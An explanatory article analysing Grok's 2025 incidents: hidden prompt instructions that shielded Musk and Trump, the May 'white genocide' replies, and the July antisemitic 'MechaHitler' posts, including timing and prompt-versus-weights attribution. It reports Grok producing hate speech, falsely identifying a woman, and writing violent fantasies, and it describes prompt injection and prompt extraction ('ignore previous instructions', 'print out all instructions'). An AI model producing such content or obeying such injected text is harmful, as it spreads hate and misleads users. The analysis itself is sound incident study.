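# Grok's 2025 system-prompt incidents: how fast they were found, and what that says about faults in a model's weights

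## How Grok replies on X, and the places where its behaviour can be changed

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which released the first version in November 2023. The name also refers to the series of large language models behind the chatbot, which are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. People use Grok through an app or a website, but it also has an account on the social network X, where it answers publicly. In May 2025 that account inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated replies, and in July it praised Hitler. Both incidents made international news, and both times xAI blamed changed instructions rather than the model. Whether that explanation is correct depends on how the account produces a reply and who can alter the process.

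In 2025 the company was called xAI. Musk later merged it into SpaceX, the rocket company, and the unit became SpaceXAI. In October 2026 he announced the name SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Chu, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, 2026; Reuters, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, 2026). The company already uses the new name in its *Release Notes*.

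Since March 2025, X users have been able to ask Grok public questions by typing its handle, @grok, in a post (heise online, *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*). *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on the account in seven days at the end of that August. Over the study's three months, from mid-August to mid-November 2025, Grok answered about 62% of such posts, at a median of roughly 14,000 replies an hour. About half of the exchanges involved a request for information, and a little over a fifth a fact-check.

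### One reply, from tag to post

Suppose someone posts a photograph of a flooded street and writes that it shows Valencia this morning. Another user replies, "@grok is this real?" The question makes no sense alone, so software first has to collect the posts above it. That software is part of the integration code, which assembles the model's instructions and context and posts its replies. A bug here can attach the wrong post, drop half the thread, or include text that nobody meant to use any more. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI said that outdated text had been included in this way in July 2025. The "upstream code path" in xAI's explanation of that incident is part of the integration code. Only the company's engineers can see or change this code, and they can usually restore the previous version within minutes once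 they know which change to reverse.

The thread is different because any X user can write in it, and posts above the tag become part of the model's input. Most calls to Grok have such posts above them. In the sample Mei and colleagues collected, about half of the calls came deep in a thread, and fewer than one in ten opened a conversation.

Next the integration code adds the system prompt, the text that the operator places before every conversation to instruct the model. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) explains that models are supposed to give the system prompt the highest priority, then the user's message, then tool results, such as those from web search. If the system prompt forbids copyrighted content and a user asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi, the model should follow the system prompt. The @grok prompt that xAI published in May 2025 described Grok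 as "extremely skeptical", according to Techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*.

The danger at this stage is that one sentence from one employee applies to every reply, including the one about Valencia. But the damage is also easy to undo, because an operator can edit the prompt instantly, without retraining the model. Neumann and colleagues found edits to Grok's prompt on X dated 9, 12 and 15 July 2025. Two computer scientists told the news site 404 Media in May 2025 that editing the prompt is how you would change a bot's output very quickly if you did not care what it did to the rest of the system, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

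Outsiders can see more of this stage at xAI than at most companies. After the May incident, xAI began publishing its prompts on GitHub. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight developers and found that only xAI and Anthropic published the prompts of their main chatbots. However, the published prompts are not necessarily the ones in use. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that a line xAI blamed for the July posts appears nowhere in the history of the published prompts, and that xAI was updating them by hand. The published prompts probably differ even more from those in use now. In September 2026, SpaceXAI's GitHub page still showed that the prompts were last changed on 18 November 2025, although the company had since released Grok 4.5 and 4.6.

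To answer a question about a flood this morning, the model also needs news. According to X, Grok can search public X posts and the web, and the model's output determines whether it does. The results then go into one long text with the thread and the system prompt. They may be false or hostile. For example, a web page can contain a sentence such as "ignore previous instructions", in the hope that the model will treat it as a command. Anyone who publishes online can affect this stage. The company can quickly block a source or turn search off, but it cannot remove all false or hostile material from the web. An outsider can read the same pages but does not know which of them Grok used for a given reply.

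The model then uses its weights to compute, from the assembled text, a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks one, appends it, and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The weights are numbers set by training. They hold what the model has learned, and only further training changes them. If training has left a falsehood or a prejudice in the weights, it can appear in a reply even though nobody wrote an instruction for it. The people who choose the training data and run the training can change the weights. Users also contribute, mostly without noticing, because X may pass public posts and exchanges with Grok to xAI as training material.

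A company can undo a fault in the weights within hours if the fault arrived with a recent version and the company kept the older one. If every version has the fault, the company must retrain the model, which can take weeks or months and may introduce new problems. Other methods fall between these two. In 2024 Anthropic found the internal components of its model Claude that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified them, and the chatbot then brought up the bridge in answer to almost anything. Platformer rightly calls this much more involved than editing a prompt. Outsiders can learn little from looking at weights, even published ones. xAI released those of its first model, Grok-1, in 2024, but they are 314 billion numbers, which nobody can read as they would a prompt. In practice outsiders learn what is in the weights mostly by asking the model questions and reading its answers.

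xAI does test before release. Its July 2025 thread on the incident, which the web page *groks instructies* reproduces in full, describes two rounds. Staff first evaluate a new model by itself. Then they connect it to @grok and test the whole system, system prompt and tools included, against the range of personas found on X; this round includes red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. An edit to the prompt or the surrounding code leaves the model as it was, so the first round has no bearing on it. Everything then depends on whether somebody repeats the second.

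Before the reply goes out, it may pass through a filter, a separate program or second model that blocks forbidden text. The filter can miss things or block harmless replies, and the company can adjust it about as fast as any other software. Evidence that @grok has one is thin. TweakTown's *Grok is now calling itself 'MechaHitler'* mentions hate-speech bans that xAI brought in after the July posts, but the release procedure in *groks instructies* includes no filtering step. Outsiders can't tell whether a filter blocked any replies to the 38% of tags that get no answer.

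Finally, the account posts the reply under the user's question. It posts 14,000 replies an hour, too many for people to read them all first. This is also the only stage everyone can see. Users can take screenshots, complain to xAI, or use X's ordinary reporting tools. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, directs users to those tools. xAI says that its technical staff monitor the account and that user feedback helps significantly. The company can delete individual posts, but not the screenshots users have taken of them. It can also switch off the whole function, which stops any misbehaviour at once, whatever the cause.

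### Faults in the prompt and faults in the weights

A prompt-level fault is misbehaviour that starts when an instruction is added and stops when it is removed, with the weights unchanged. The fault is prompt-level whether a person typed the instruction into the system prompt or the integration code appended it by mistake. A weight-level fault comes from training and persists under ordinary instructions until the company retrains or replaces the model. Some weight-level faults appear only in response to a trigger, such as a specific input or context, and the model looks normal until the trigger occurs.

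The definitions are clean, but actual replies often are not. Write *S* for the system prompt, *T* for the thread, *R* for the search results and *W* for the weights. The reply is then a draw from a probability distribution:

P(reply | *S*, *T*, *R*; *W*)

An instruction changes *S* but not *W*, so it can only elicit what the weights can already produce. A model trained on no Finnish text will not write Finnish, whatever the prompt says. If the training data included a lot of extremist forum text, the model can imitate that text when something in *S* or *T* prompts it to, unless later training has made such replies unlikely.

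This limits what engineers can learn by deleting a line from the prompt and running the same thread again. If the reply is now harmless, they can conclude that, with those weights, the misbehaviour needed the line. But the test varies *S* and holds *W* fixed, so it cannot show how a differently trained model would have responded to the same line. That model might have replied harmlessly, in which case the training was also part of the cause.

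Musk came close to conceding this on 12 July 2025, four days after the Hitler posts. He wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*). The foundation model is the trained model underneath the chatbot. In the same post he promised that the next one would be much better, so he had an interest in blaming the current one. Still, his diagnosis is hard to reconcile with xAI's statement, from the same weekend, that the cause was independent of the underlying model. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, had already judged that the training, the instructions and the material Grok gathers all likely played a role.

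A prompt can also hide a fault in the weights. When an update in spring 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users excessively, the company first edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, though it had come from training. A fault that disappears after a prompt edit may therefore have come from the prompt or the weights, depending on whether the edit removed an instruction that caused the fault or added one that suppressed it.

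### Detection, attribution and mitigation

Coverage of such incidents tends to say that a company "fixed it within hours", without separating detection, attribution and mitigation. Detection time runs from when a change goes live to the first known public report of the misbehaviour. Attribution means establishing which change caused it. Mitigation time runs from when the change goes live to when the misbehaviour stops, by whatever means.

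In an invented example, an engineer adds a line to a bot's system prompt at 9:00 that makes it recommend bicycles. At 9:02 the bot answers a question about train times by praising a folding bike, and eleven people see the reply. At 10:10 an employee notices something odd and mentions it to a colleague. At 10:40 a user posts a screenshot and asks what is going on. At 13:00 the company switches off replies. At 16:30 an engineer finds the faulty line by deleting lines one at a time, and at 17:00 the bot returns without it.

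The detection time is one hour and 40 minutes. The employee's remark does not count because it was not public, and the bad reply at 9:02 does not count because nobody had yet reported it. If a complaint from 9:30 turned up later, the figure would shrink, so a detection time is an upper limit. The mitigation time is four hours. Attribution came at 16:30, seven and a half hours after the change and well after the misbehaviour had stopped. The same order can also happen in real incidents, because people can use an off switch without knowing the cause.

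Now suppose that the bicycles had come from training, in a new version of the model that went live at 9:00. The screenshot could still appear at 10:40, and the company could still switch off replies at 13:00. But at 17:00 there would be no line to delete, so the company would have to keep the bot off, go back to an older model or wait for a new one. A short mitigation time therefore doesn't show that the fault has been repaired, or which kind of fault it was.

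Some writers argue that AI developers are better placed than natural selection, which shaped human beings with nobody watching the results, because a developer learns of a bad outcome quickly and corrects it. Their argument is about what training produces. The Grok incidents look like examples of this quick correction, since users noticed both within hours and the behaviour stopped within a day, but xAI says it corrected a set of instructions.

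## February to May 2025: hidden instructions and the "white genocide" replies

xAI first blamed an instruction for Grok's behaviour in February 2025, about a week after it released a new model, Grok 3. The model had already embarrassed the company once. When users asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, it named Donald Trump or Musk, and staff stopped this by adding a line to the prompt that kept Grok from commenting on the question. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), they promised a permanent fix once they had found the root cause.

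Grok 3 also called Musk the biggest spreader of misinformation. Over the weekend of 22 and 23 February, users discovered that somebody had tried to stop that too. Some had asked "Who is the biggest misinformation spreader?" with the "Think" setting on, which displays the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before its answer. The chain of thought showed that Grok had explicit instructions not to mention Trump or Musk. TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions* (2025) reports that the site's staff reproduced this once. A user called "Wyatt Walls" then posted a screenshot of the instruction: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." In the post, which Latin Times (2025) reproduced, Walls placed the line in the part of the prompt that deals with search results. Finding the instruction took no special skill;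 eWeek describes a user who told Grok to "print out all instructions" it followed when looking for sources.

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led its engineering, confirmed the finding on Sunday. An employee had pushed the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. The employee had come from OpenAI and "hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Babuschkin said that Musk had no part in it and that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. By the time TechCrunch published on Sunday morning, Grok was naming Trump again.

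Babuschkin took the episode as proof that leaving the prompts visible works. Outsiders did find the instruction and get it removed, which partly supports him, but the same prompt told Grok never to display the prompt. Babuschkin explained this as a precaution against the text slipping into replies. xAI did not say when the change went live, so the detection time is unknown. The Decoder was still reporting on 22 February that Grok called Musk the biggest purveyor of misinformation, which suggests that the instruction was no more than a day or two old when it was found. This is weak evidence, because Grok's answers varied from one attempt to the next.

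In April The Decoder asked the question again. Grok 2 and Grok 3 both answered that the biggest spreader was hard to identify, even when the question was rephrased. Yet xAI said that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that the company may have used further training or some other control on its servers. Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a call for openness about such controls. If so, the old behaviour had returned through a change that users could not find by getting Grok to print out its prompt.

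### 14 May, hour by hour

In May the instruction added material to replies instead of keeping it out. The material was about "white genocide", a conspiracy theory that white people, in this version South African farmers, are being deliberately exterminated. The topic was in the news that week. The Trump administration had flown in a first group of white South Africans as refugees on Monday 12 May, and Musk, who was born in South Africa, had been promoting the claim on X.

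xAI later dated the change to "approximately 3:15 AM PST" on Wednesday 14 May. What Grok posted in the next few hours is poorly documented. The earliest public report that journalists have singled out is a post by Aric Toler, who does visual investigations for the New York Times. "I can't stop reading the Grok reply page," Toler wrote above four screenshots, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's Grok AI is spamming X users*. Both The Decoder and Gizmodo's *Grok AI Is Replying to Random Tweets With Information About 'White Genocide'* credit Toler with spotting the behaviour first.

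The post's ID gives its exact time. X numbers posts with 64-bit integers, in which the lowest 22 bits hold a machine number and a running count. The bits above them are a clock that counts milliseconds from a moment in November 2010. Shifting the ID right by 22 bits, which means dividing it by 2²² (4,194,304) and dropping the remainder, leaves only the clock. Adding 1,288,834,974,657 converts the result to Unix time, the number of milliseconds since the start of 1970. For Toler's post, 1922705767901114845, the sum is:

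1922705767901114845 ÷ 4,194,304 = 458,408,777,213 (remainder dropped)

458,408,777,213 + 1,288,834,974,657 = 1,747,243,751,870

The formula dates Toler's post to 17:29:11 UTC on 14 May 2025, or 10:29 a.m. in California. It also works on a post that Wikipedia's account published in February 2025, number 1888944671579078978, which it dates to 13:34 UTC on the 10th of that month. The result for Toler's post is consistent with a Grok reply from 14 May, quoted by VentureBeat, that cites a user's post about Musk's influence on the bot and gives its time as 17:57. If that time is in UTC, people were already arguing over the cause within half an hour of Toler's post.

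Detection took 7 hours and 14 minutes if the "PST" in xAI's statement meant local California time. People write "PST" all year round, but in May California is on daylight time, an hour ahead of PST. If xAI meant PST literally, the change went live at 4:15 a.m. local time and detection took 6 hours and 14 minutes.

Either way it is an upper limit, and somebody probably did complain before Toler. One of the replies in Toler's screenshots begins by explaining that Grok's "focus on white genocide" comes from worries about attacks on farms, which reads like an answer to someone who had asked why Grok kept bringing it up. NZCity's *For hours, chatbot Grok wanted to talk about a 'white genocide'* (2025), a reprint of an Australian Broadcasting Corporation article, quotes the same sentence after the words "I'm not going erratic". If both quotations come from one reply, a user had publicly told Grok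 that it was going erratic before Toler posted anything. Such complaints are easy to miss, because *Asking Grok* (2026) found that the median Grok reply gets 44 impressions, and a complaint under it presumably gets fewer.

A few reports put the start earlier still. Newser's *Musk's Chatbot Is Acting Up* (2025) dates the replies to Tuesday, citing NBC News. SiliconANGLE's *XAI's chatbot Grok just went on the fritz* (2025), updated on Wednesday evening, refers to "the last few days". If they are right, either xAI gave the wrong time or there was an earlier change that it never mentioned. But neither outlet cites a specific off-topic reply from before Wednesday, and "Tuesday" in an article posted on Thursday morning could easily be a slip. A single link to a Tuesday reply would reopen the question, even if X has since deleted the reply, because the link contains the reply's ID.

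By Wednesday afternoon on the US east coast, Grok was clearly bringing up South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. A baseball account asked for the season statistics of Gunnar Henderson, the Baltimore Orioles' shortstop. Four minutes later Grok gave a figure, then continued with "Regarding the South African context" and discussed farm murders and "Kill the Boer", an anti-apartheid chant whose title uses a word for a white farmer. It also raised the subject with users who asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service and about the cost of switching business software. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* mentions a version in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, the *Star Wars* character.

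CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025) reports that its journalists got the "white genocide" replies when they tested Grok from multiple X accounts, which rules out forged screenshots and a fault confined to one user. Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial politics* (2025), an Associated Press report, includes an interview with Jennifer Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who ran her own test. She posted a photo from the Westminster Kennel Club dog show and asked, "is this true?" Grok's answer began, "The claim of white genocide is highly controversial". Golbeck concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response, because a chatbot's output normally varies at random and these replies kept making nearly identical points.

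The change altered many of Grok's replies but not all of them, so a single test could have missed it. Gizmodo's staff asked "is this true?" under a comedy writer's picture of a puppy, and Grok replied about white genocide. When they asked the same question under a well-known joke about spending $3,600 on candles, Grok correctly explained the joke. It also gave a normal answer to a question about a *Time* article. Golbeck's statement that it hardly mattered what a user had written therefore goes a little too far.

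It is less clear when the behaviour stopped. At 6:45 p.m. Eastern, twelve and a half hours after the change, Gizmodo added a note that X seemed to have deleted Grok's reply about the puppy "along with so many others", but this doesn't show that Grok had stopped writing new ones. The Associated Press reported that xAI made its fixes on Wednesday too, and by Thursday morning CNBC was getting different answers. The mitigation time was therefore more than seven hours, since Grok was still producing the replies when Toler posted, and less than 21 if the fix came before midnight in California. The "few hours" reported by 404 Media and Platformer covers only the period when people noticed the replies and omits most of the morning.

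### Grok's statements about its own instructions

In some replies that day, Grok appeared to disclose its instructions. In a thread about a congressional hearing, a user asked whether Robert F. Kennedy Jr. spreads misinformation. Grok wrote a paragraph about Kennedy and then added, unprompted, "I'm instructed to accept white genocide as real" (Thompson, 2025, *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims*). It told another user that its creators at xAI had given it such an instruction and that this conflicted with its design. When CNBC asked whether someone had programmed it to discuss the subject, Grok replied that it "appears I was instructed". On Thursday morning, Grok answered that it had not been programmed to promote any such thing.

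These statements are weaker evidence than they seem. A language model has no record of who configured it or why. It can repeat what is in its context, and beyond that it produces whatever answer is plausible. On Wednesday afternoon the context often included search results in which people speculated that Musk had tampered with the bot, and the replies to CNBC cited such posts and articles. The Kennedy reply is better evidence because the user's question had nothing to do with instructions. Thursday's denial isn't evidence either way, because staff had removed the line from the prompt and the model could no longer read it.

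Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, received the most detailed of Grok's supposed confessions, which Grok presented as the verbatim text of the instruction. According to the text quoted in Landymore's *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants*, Grok was to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real, acknowledge that the issue was complex, and include this perspective "even if the query is unrelated". Tufekci warned that Grok might have made it up. The text closely matches the replies, which were off topic and heavily hedged, but a model that had read descriptions of those replies could have composed it to fit. Golbeck thought that someone had made a mistake and that the answer came up far more often than intended. If Tufekci's text is genuine, there was no such mistake, because whoever wrote it asked for off-topic replies. xAI did not publish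 the wording, so it is still unclear whether the text is genuine.

Experts had better reasons than Grok's own account for suspecting the prompt. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that a more careful change to the weights would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer. Guzdial guessed that xAI was placing a block of text about South Africa in front of whatever users wrote. The replies slightly support this, because phrases such as "Regarding the South African context" read as if the subject had already come up, as it would have if the integration code had just inserted it. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the system prompt but was less willing to rule out training. Fine-tuning, a short extra training run on new examples, can make a model apply a newly learned pattern everywhere. The strongest evidence against that explanation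 is how quickly the behaviour came and went, although going back to an older version of the model would also have ended it quickly.

Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, had a different theory. Several replies referred to a "Post Analysis", and Fraser suspected that the bad instruction had gone to a second model, hidden from users, that wrote a commentary on each thread. If he was right, the fault was still in a prompt, but not in Grok's own system prompt, so reading a published copy of that prompt would not have revealed it.

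The model's weights also influenced the replies. In most of those quoted, Grok called the claim debated, and in several it added that official figures show ordinary crime. In one reply from the same day, it wrote that the claim "lacks evidence". If the instruction was to treat the genocide as real, it made Grok keep raising the subject but did not get it to fully endorse the claim.

### xAI's explanation and promises

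xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day and then posted a statement late on Thursday 15 May. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) carries a time stamp of 4:50 a.m. UTC on Friday, so the public attribution came no more than 42 hours and 35 minutes after the change. According to the company, an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the reply bot on X had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", in violation of its policies and core values. Whoever did it had circumvented the review that prompt changes were supposed to go through.

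In the same statement, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised to add checks so that no employee could edit the prompt without review, and to set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers "not caught by automated systems". That last phrase implies that automated systems already existed and that they missed this incident, or at least did not stop it before users saw it. xAI did not say when its own staff first noticed the problem or what time they reversed the change.

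xAI did not name the person responsible, and no name appears to have come out since. Many headlines blamed a "rogue employee". CNN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted white genocide mentions* attributes the phrase to the company, but it came from Grok, in a jokey reply to a user on Friday that NDTV's *A rogue employee tweaked my prompts* (2025) reproduces. In its statement, xAI referred only to an "unauthorized modification" and, further down, made the promise about employees. CNN asked whether the person had lost their job and got no answer. Many people suspected Musk, who had a motive and could presumably have ordered such a change, but no direct evidence has appeared. The February change was put down to a well-meaning newcomer who skipped a step, but xAI offered no motive for the May change and did not explain how somebody had got around the review.

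Within days of xAI opening its prompts to suggestions, an outside programmer known as ExistentialEnso proposed a line instructing Grok to always treat claims of white genocide in South Africa as true, and an xAI engineer accepted it. Someone reversed the change before it took effect on X, so one check worked, but the engineer who accepted the line was part of the review that xAI had just promised to tighten.

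### The Holocaust reply

On Thursday 15 May, after the South Africa replies had apparently ended, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok attributed the figure of about six million to mainstream sources, then said it was sceptical because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". It also condemned the genocide without reservation. Mediaite's *Elon Musk's AI Bot Grok Claims 'Unauthorized Change' Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025) quotes the exchange, which *Rolling Stone* had reported first. Historians agree on the figure of about six million, which they derive from Nazi Germany's own documents and from population figures before and after the war.

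The next day another user asked Grok to explain the Holocaust answer. Its reply attributed the answer to the unauthorised change of 14 May, which had supposedly made it question mainstream narratives until xAI corrected this by the 15th. Some outlets reported this as xAI's explanation, but The Independent (2025) attributes it to the chatbot, and The Decoder noted on 19 May that xAI had not clarified whether the change and the answer were connected. Another Grok reply, quoted by Futurism, instead described the answer as "nuanced, not skeptical". Grok's explanation is no better as evidence than Wednesday's replies about its own behaviour, and by Friday the model could have drawn on news stories about an unauthorised change.

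If the explanation is nonetheless true, xAI had described the change too narrowly, because a "specific response on a political topic" does not cover doubts about the Holocaust. Part of the change was probably also still active on Thursday, after the replies that everybody was watching for had stopped. The fix would then have been incomplete for a while, and nobody outside the company would have known if one user had not asked about an unrelated subject.

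The Holocaust reply may instead have come from the prompt that xAI published on Thursday as the clean version. In that "extremely skeptical" prompt, xAI told Grok not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", and the reply follows this instruction almost exactly. Grok had also written under the puppy picture on Wednesday that it was "skeptical of both sides" and that mainstream sources could downplay real fears. If the published instruction was the cause, the fault lay in text that xAI had approved, and restoring the earlier prompt could not have removed it.

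The line was still in the prompt when the Australian Broadcasting Corporation looked at it some days later, yet The Decoder found on 21 May that Grok was answering questions about the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources. So the line did not produce denial every time. It may have done so only occasionally, or xAI may have changed something else in the meantime. An engineer could find out by asking the question a few hundred times with the line and a few hundred times without it, on the same weights. xAI has published no such test, and one bad reply followed by a few good ones is too little evidence to tell whether the approved prompt or the unauthorised change caused the bad reply.

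## July 2025: the "MechaHitler" posts and the dispute over their cause

After May, anyone could read the prompt xAI had published for Grok. When Grok behaved oddly in July, many people checked the prompt and found a line that seemed to explain the behavior. Four days after the worst posts, xAI blamed other instructions, at least one of which had never been in the published prompt.

Musk had been complaining about Grok since June. It had told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. That was correct, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". He promised to have Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then to retrain it on the result, and he asked X users for "divisive facts" to help.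 Axios noted that their suggestions included Holocaust denial.

### From 4 July to 12 July

On Friday 4 July, Musk wrote on X that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference, but he did not say what the company had changed. The next day, a user posted that enjoying films becomes almost impossible "once you know". Another user asked Grok what there was to know, and it listed anti-white stereotypes, forced diversity and historical revisionism. When someone asked whether a particular group was behind this, Grok named Jewish executives. Fast Company (2025) dates the exchange to Saturday, and The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* mentions that Gizmodo had reported on it by Sunday. According to eWeek, Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" of the media antisemitic as recently as June.

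Grok had not become uniformly right-wing. On the same Saturday, it blamed Trump's and Musk's cuts to the weather services for some of the deaths in that weekend's floods in Texas. But it also told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation. *No, Grok, No*, by the blogger Zvi, reproduces that thread, in which one person objects that the published prompts "haven't changed". If that was true, the exchange took place before the published prompts changed on Sunday evening.

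The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* reports that xAI added new lines to the published prompt on Sunday 6 July at 7:01 p.m. Eastern. The company instructed Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as it could substantiate them well. Wyatt Walls, who had posted the hidden instruction in February, pointed out that the same edit removed warnings about X posts and web search results. Other accounts are less exact and give different dates. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, cites a programmer who put the change on Monday, and Informed Comment (2025) puts it on 4 July.

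At about 11 p.m. Pacific on Monday 7 July, xAI also changed the integration code. Nobody outside the company could see this change, and xAI did not mention it publicly until the apology.

On Tuesday 8 July the replies became far worse. Many of them concerned a troll account on X under the name Cindy Steinberg, whose owner had called children who died at a Christian summer camp in the floods "future fascists". Grok said that a woman in a screenshot of a video was the account's owner, but NPR found what appears to be the same video, posted on TikTok in 2021, and the woman seems to have had no connection with the account. Grok also repeated an antisemitic catchphrase about the surname Steinberg. When a user asked which twentieth-century figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, it named Hitler, and it told another user that his methods would work because they were total. It also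 called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the 1992 video game *Wolfenstein 3D*, and wrote violent sexual fantasies about a real user, with advice on breaking into his house.

In a letter to Musk published by the Office of Sen. Hickenlooper (2025), fourteen senators and two representatives later wrote that Grok had repeated one trope more than 100 times in an hour. If @grok replied as often in July as it did that autumn, those posts would still be fewer than one in a hundred of its replies in that hour.

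xAI disabled @grok at about 3:13 p.m. Pacific, which is 6:13 p.m. Eastern, according to the thread reproduced in *groks instructies*. For a while the account still replied with pictures, and then those stopped as well. People could go on using Grok in its private tab, as Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, reported for CNN. At about 7 p.m. Eastern the account posted a statement that xAI was removing the posts, had taken steps to block hate speech, and could quickly "update the model where training could be improved". Late that day xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt, according to Ars Technica's *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"*.

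On Wednesday, X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, resigned without saying whether her decision was related to the posts. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and that evening xAI presented Grok 4, a release it had planned before the incident. The apology came overnight from Friday to Saturday 12 July, when xAI also switched the account back on.

### Sixteen hours, two days or four days

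xAI said that the faulty update was active for 16 hours. From 11 p.m. on Monday to 3:13 p.m. on Tuesday is 16 hours and 13 minutes, so xAI was counting up to the moment it switched the bot off. That is a mitigation time, but only for someone who accepts the code update as the start. Counted from the new lines in the published prompt, mitigation took 47 hours and 12 minutes. Counted from Musk's announcement, it took about four days.

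The choice matters because the antisemitism did not all begin at once. The Hollywood replies came two days before the code update, so the update cannot have caused them. They also came before the "politically incorrect" line appeared in the published prompt, but that line may still have caused them. xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, so the line may have been in use for a day or two before it was published, which would fit the date in Informed Comment. Another possible cause is further training, if that was part of the improvement Musk announced on Friday.

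Perhaps nothing relevant had changed by Saturday. Asking whether "a particular group" injects subversive themes into films is a leading question, and Grok's answers varied between attempts. The contrast with June hints at a change, but it rests on a few replies to questions that were probably worded differently.

The Hollywood replies were detected within about two days of Musk's announcement, and quite possibly much sooner. The published accounts give no hour for the praise of Hitler. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article for *Fortune* appeared at 10:53 a.m. Eastern on Tuesday, almost nine hours after the code update. It covered users who accused Grok of leaning to the right and did not mention Hitler. The worst posts had probably not spread far by then, although the article may have been finished earlier.

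xAI said that it "observed undesired responses" on Tuesday morning and began investigating at once. If that means before noon in California, the company left the bot running for more than three hours after noticing. The first public complaint about Hitler came at some point before the shutdown, so detection took less than 16 hours and 13 minutes. A link to an early complaint would settle the matter to the second, as Toler's post did for May.

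The code was live for 16 hours, the first on Monday and the rest on Tuesday, but the bad replies may have started much later, when people found out what they could get Grok to write. No source shows that Grok was praising Hitler through the night. 80,000 Hours' video about the incident, *MechaHitler*, describes a "full-scale Nazi meltdown" that lasted 16 hours, all on Tuesday.

xAI published its full explanation about four days after the code update, compared with less than two days for the "white genocide" replies in May. Before then, it had deleted a different line from the one it eventually blamed. It may have done this as a precaution or because it suspected the wrong line on Tuesday.

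### The revived instructions

xAI's explanation in July was much more specific than in May, because this time it published the text. The code update had added a block of deprecated instructions, meaning instructions that xAI had retired, to what the model read. There were eleven of them, five under the heading "Formatting". Some are harmless, such as the instruction to reply in the language of the post. Others describe Grok as "maximally based", which is internet slang for voicing unpopular opinions without apology, and as "extremely skeptical", a phrase also found in the prompt that xAI had published in May.

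Engineers ran ablations, removing parts of the text and checking whether the misbehaviour remained. They attributed it to three lines. In one, xAI told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. In another, xAI told it to understand "the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its reply. The third was an instruction to answer "just like a human" and keep things engaging. Two of the three came under "Formatting", where a reviewer might not expect anything dangerous.

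Grok answered "Hitler" to a question in the comments under a post by Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, a social network popular with the far right. The thread, *T* in the formula given earlier, was therefore full of people who would have welcomed that answer. An instruction to match their tone turns *T* into something close to a second system prompt. Grok's own replies also become part of *T*, so each new reply has to fit in with the earlier ones. xAI described this when it said that the lines made Grok reinforce leanings that users had already triggered in a thread, "including any hate speech".

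Nate Persily, a professor at Stanford Law School, said in the Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to 'tell like it is.'* (2025) that the bigger question may be whether the rants came from mass prodding by users or from instructions that had been flawed all along. If xAI is right, they came from both, because the instructions made the prodding work. Musk gave much the same explanation in a remark quoted by PC Gamer, blaming "a system prompt regression" that let people manipulate Grok.

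Some of the evidence for this account does not depend on xAI's word. Grok's most notorious reply seems to echo the revived text. A user had apparently made Grok choose between the names "Gigajew" and "MechaHitler", and it picked the second as "engineered for maximum based output". One would expect such wording if Grok had been given the words "maximally based", but it is weak evidence by itself because "based" is common slang on X.

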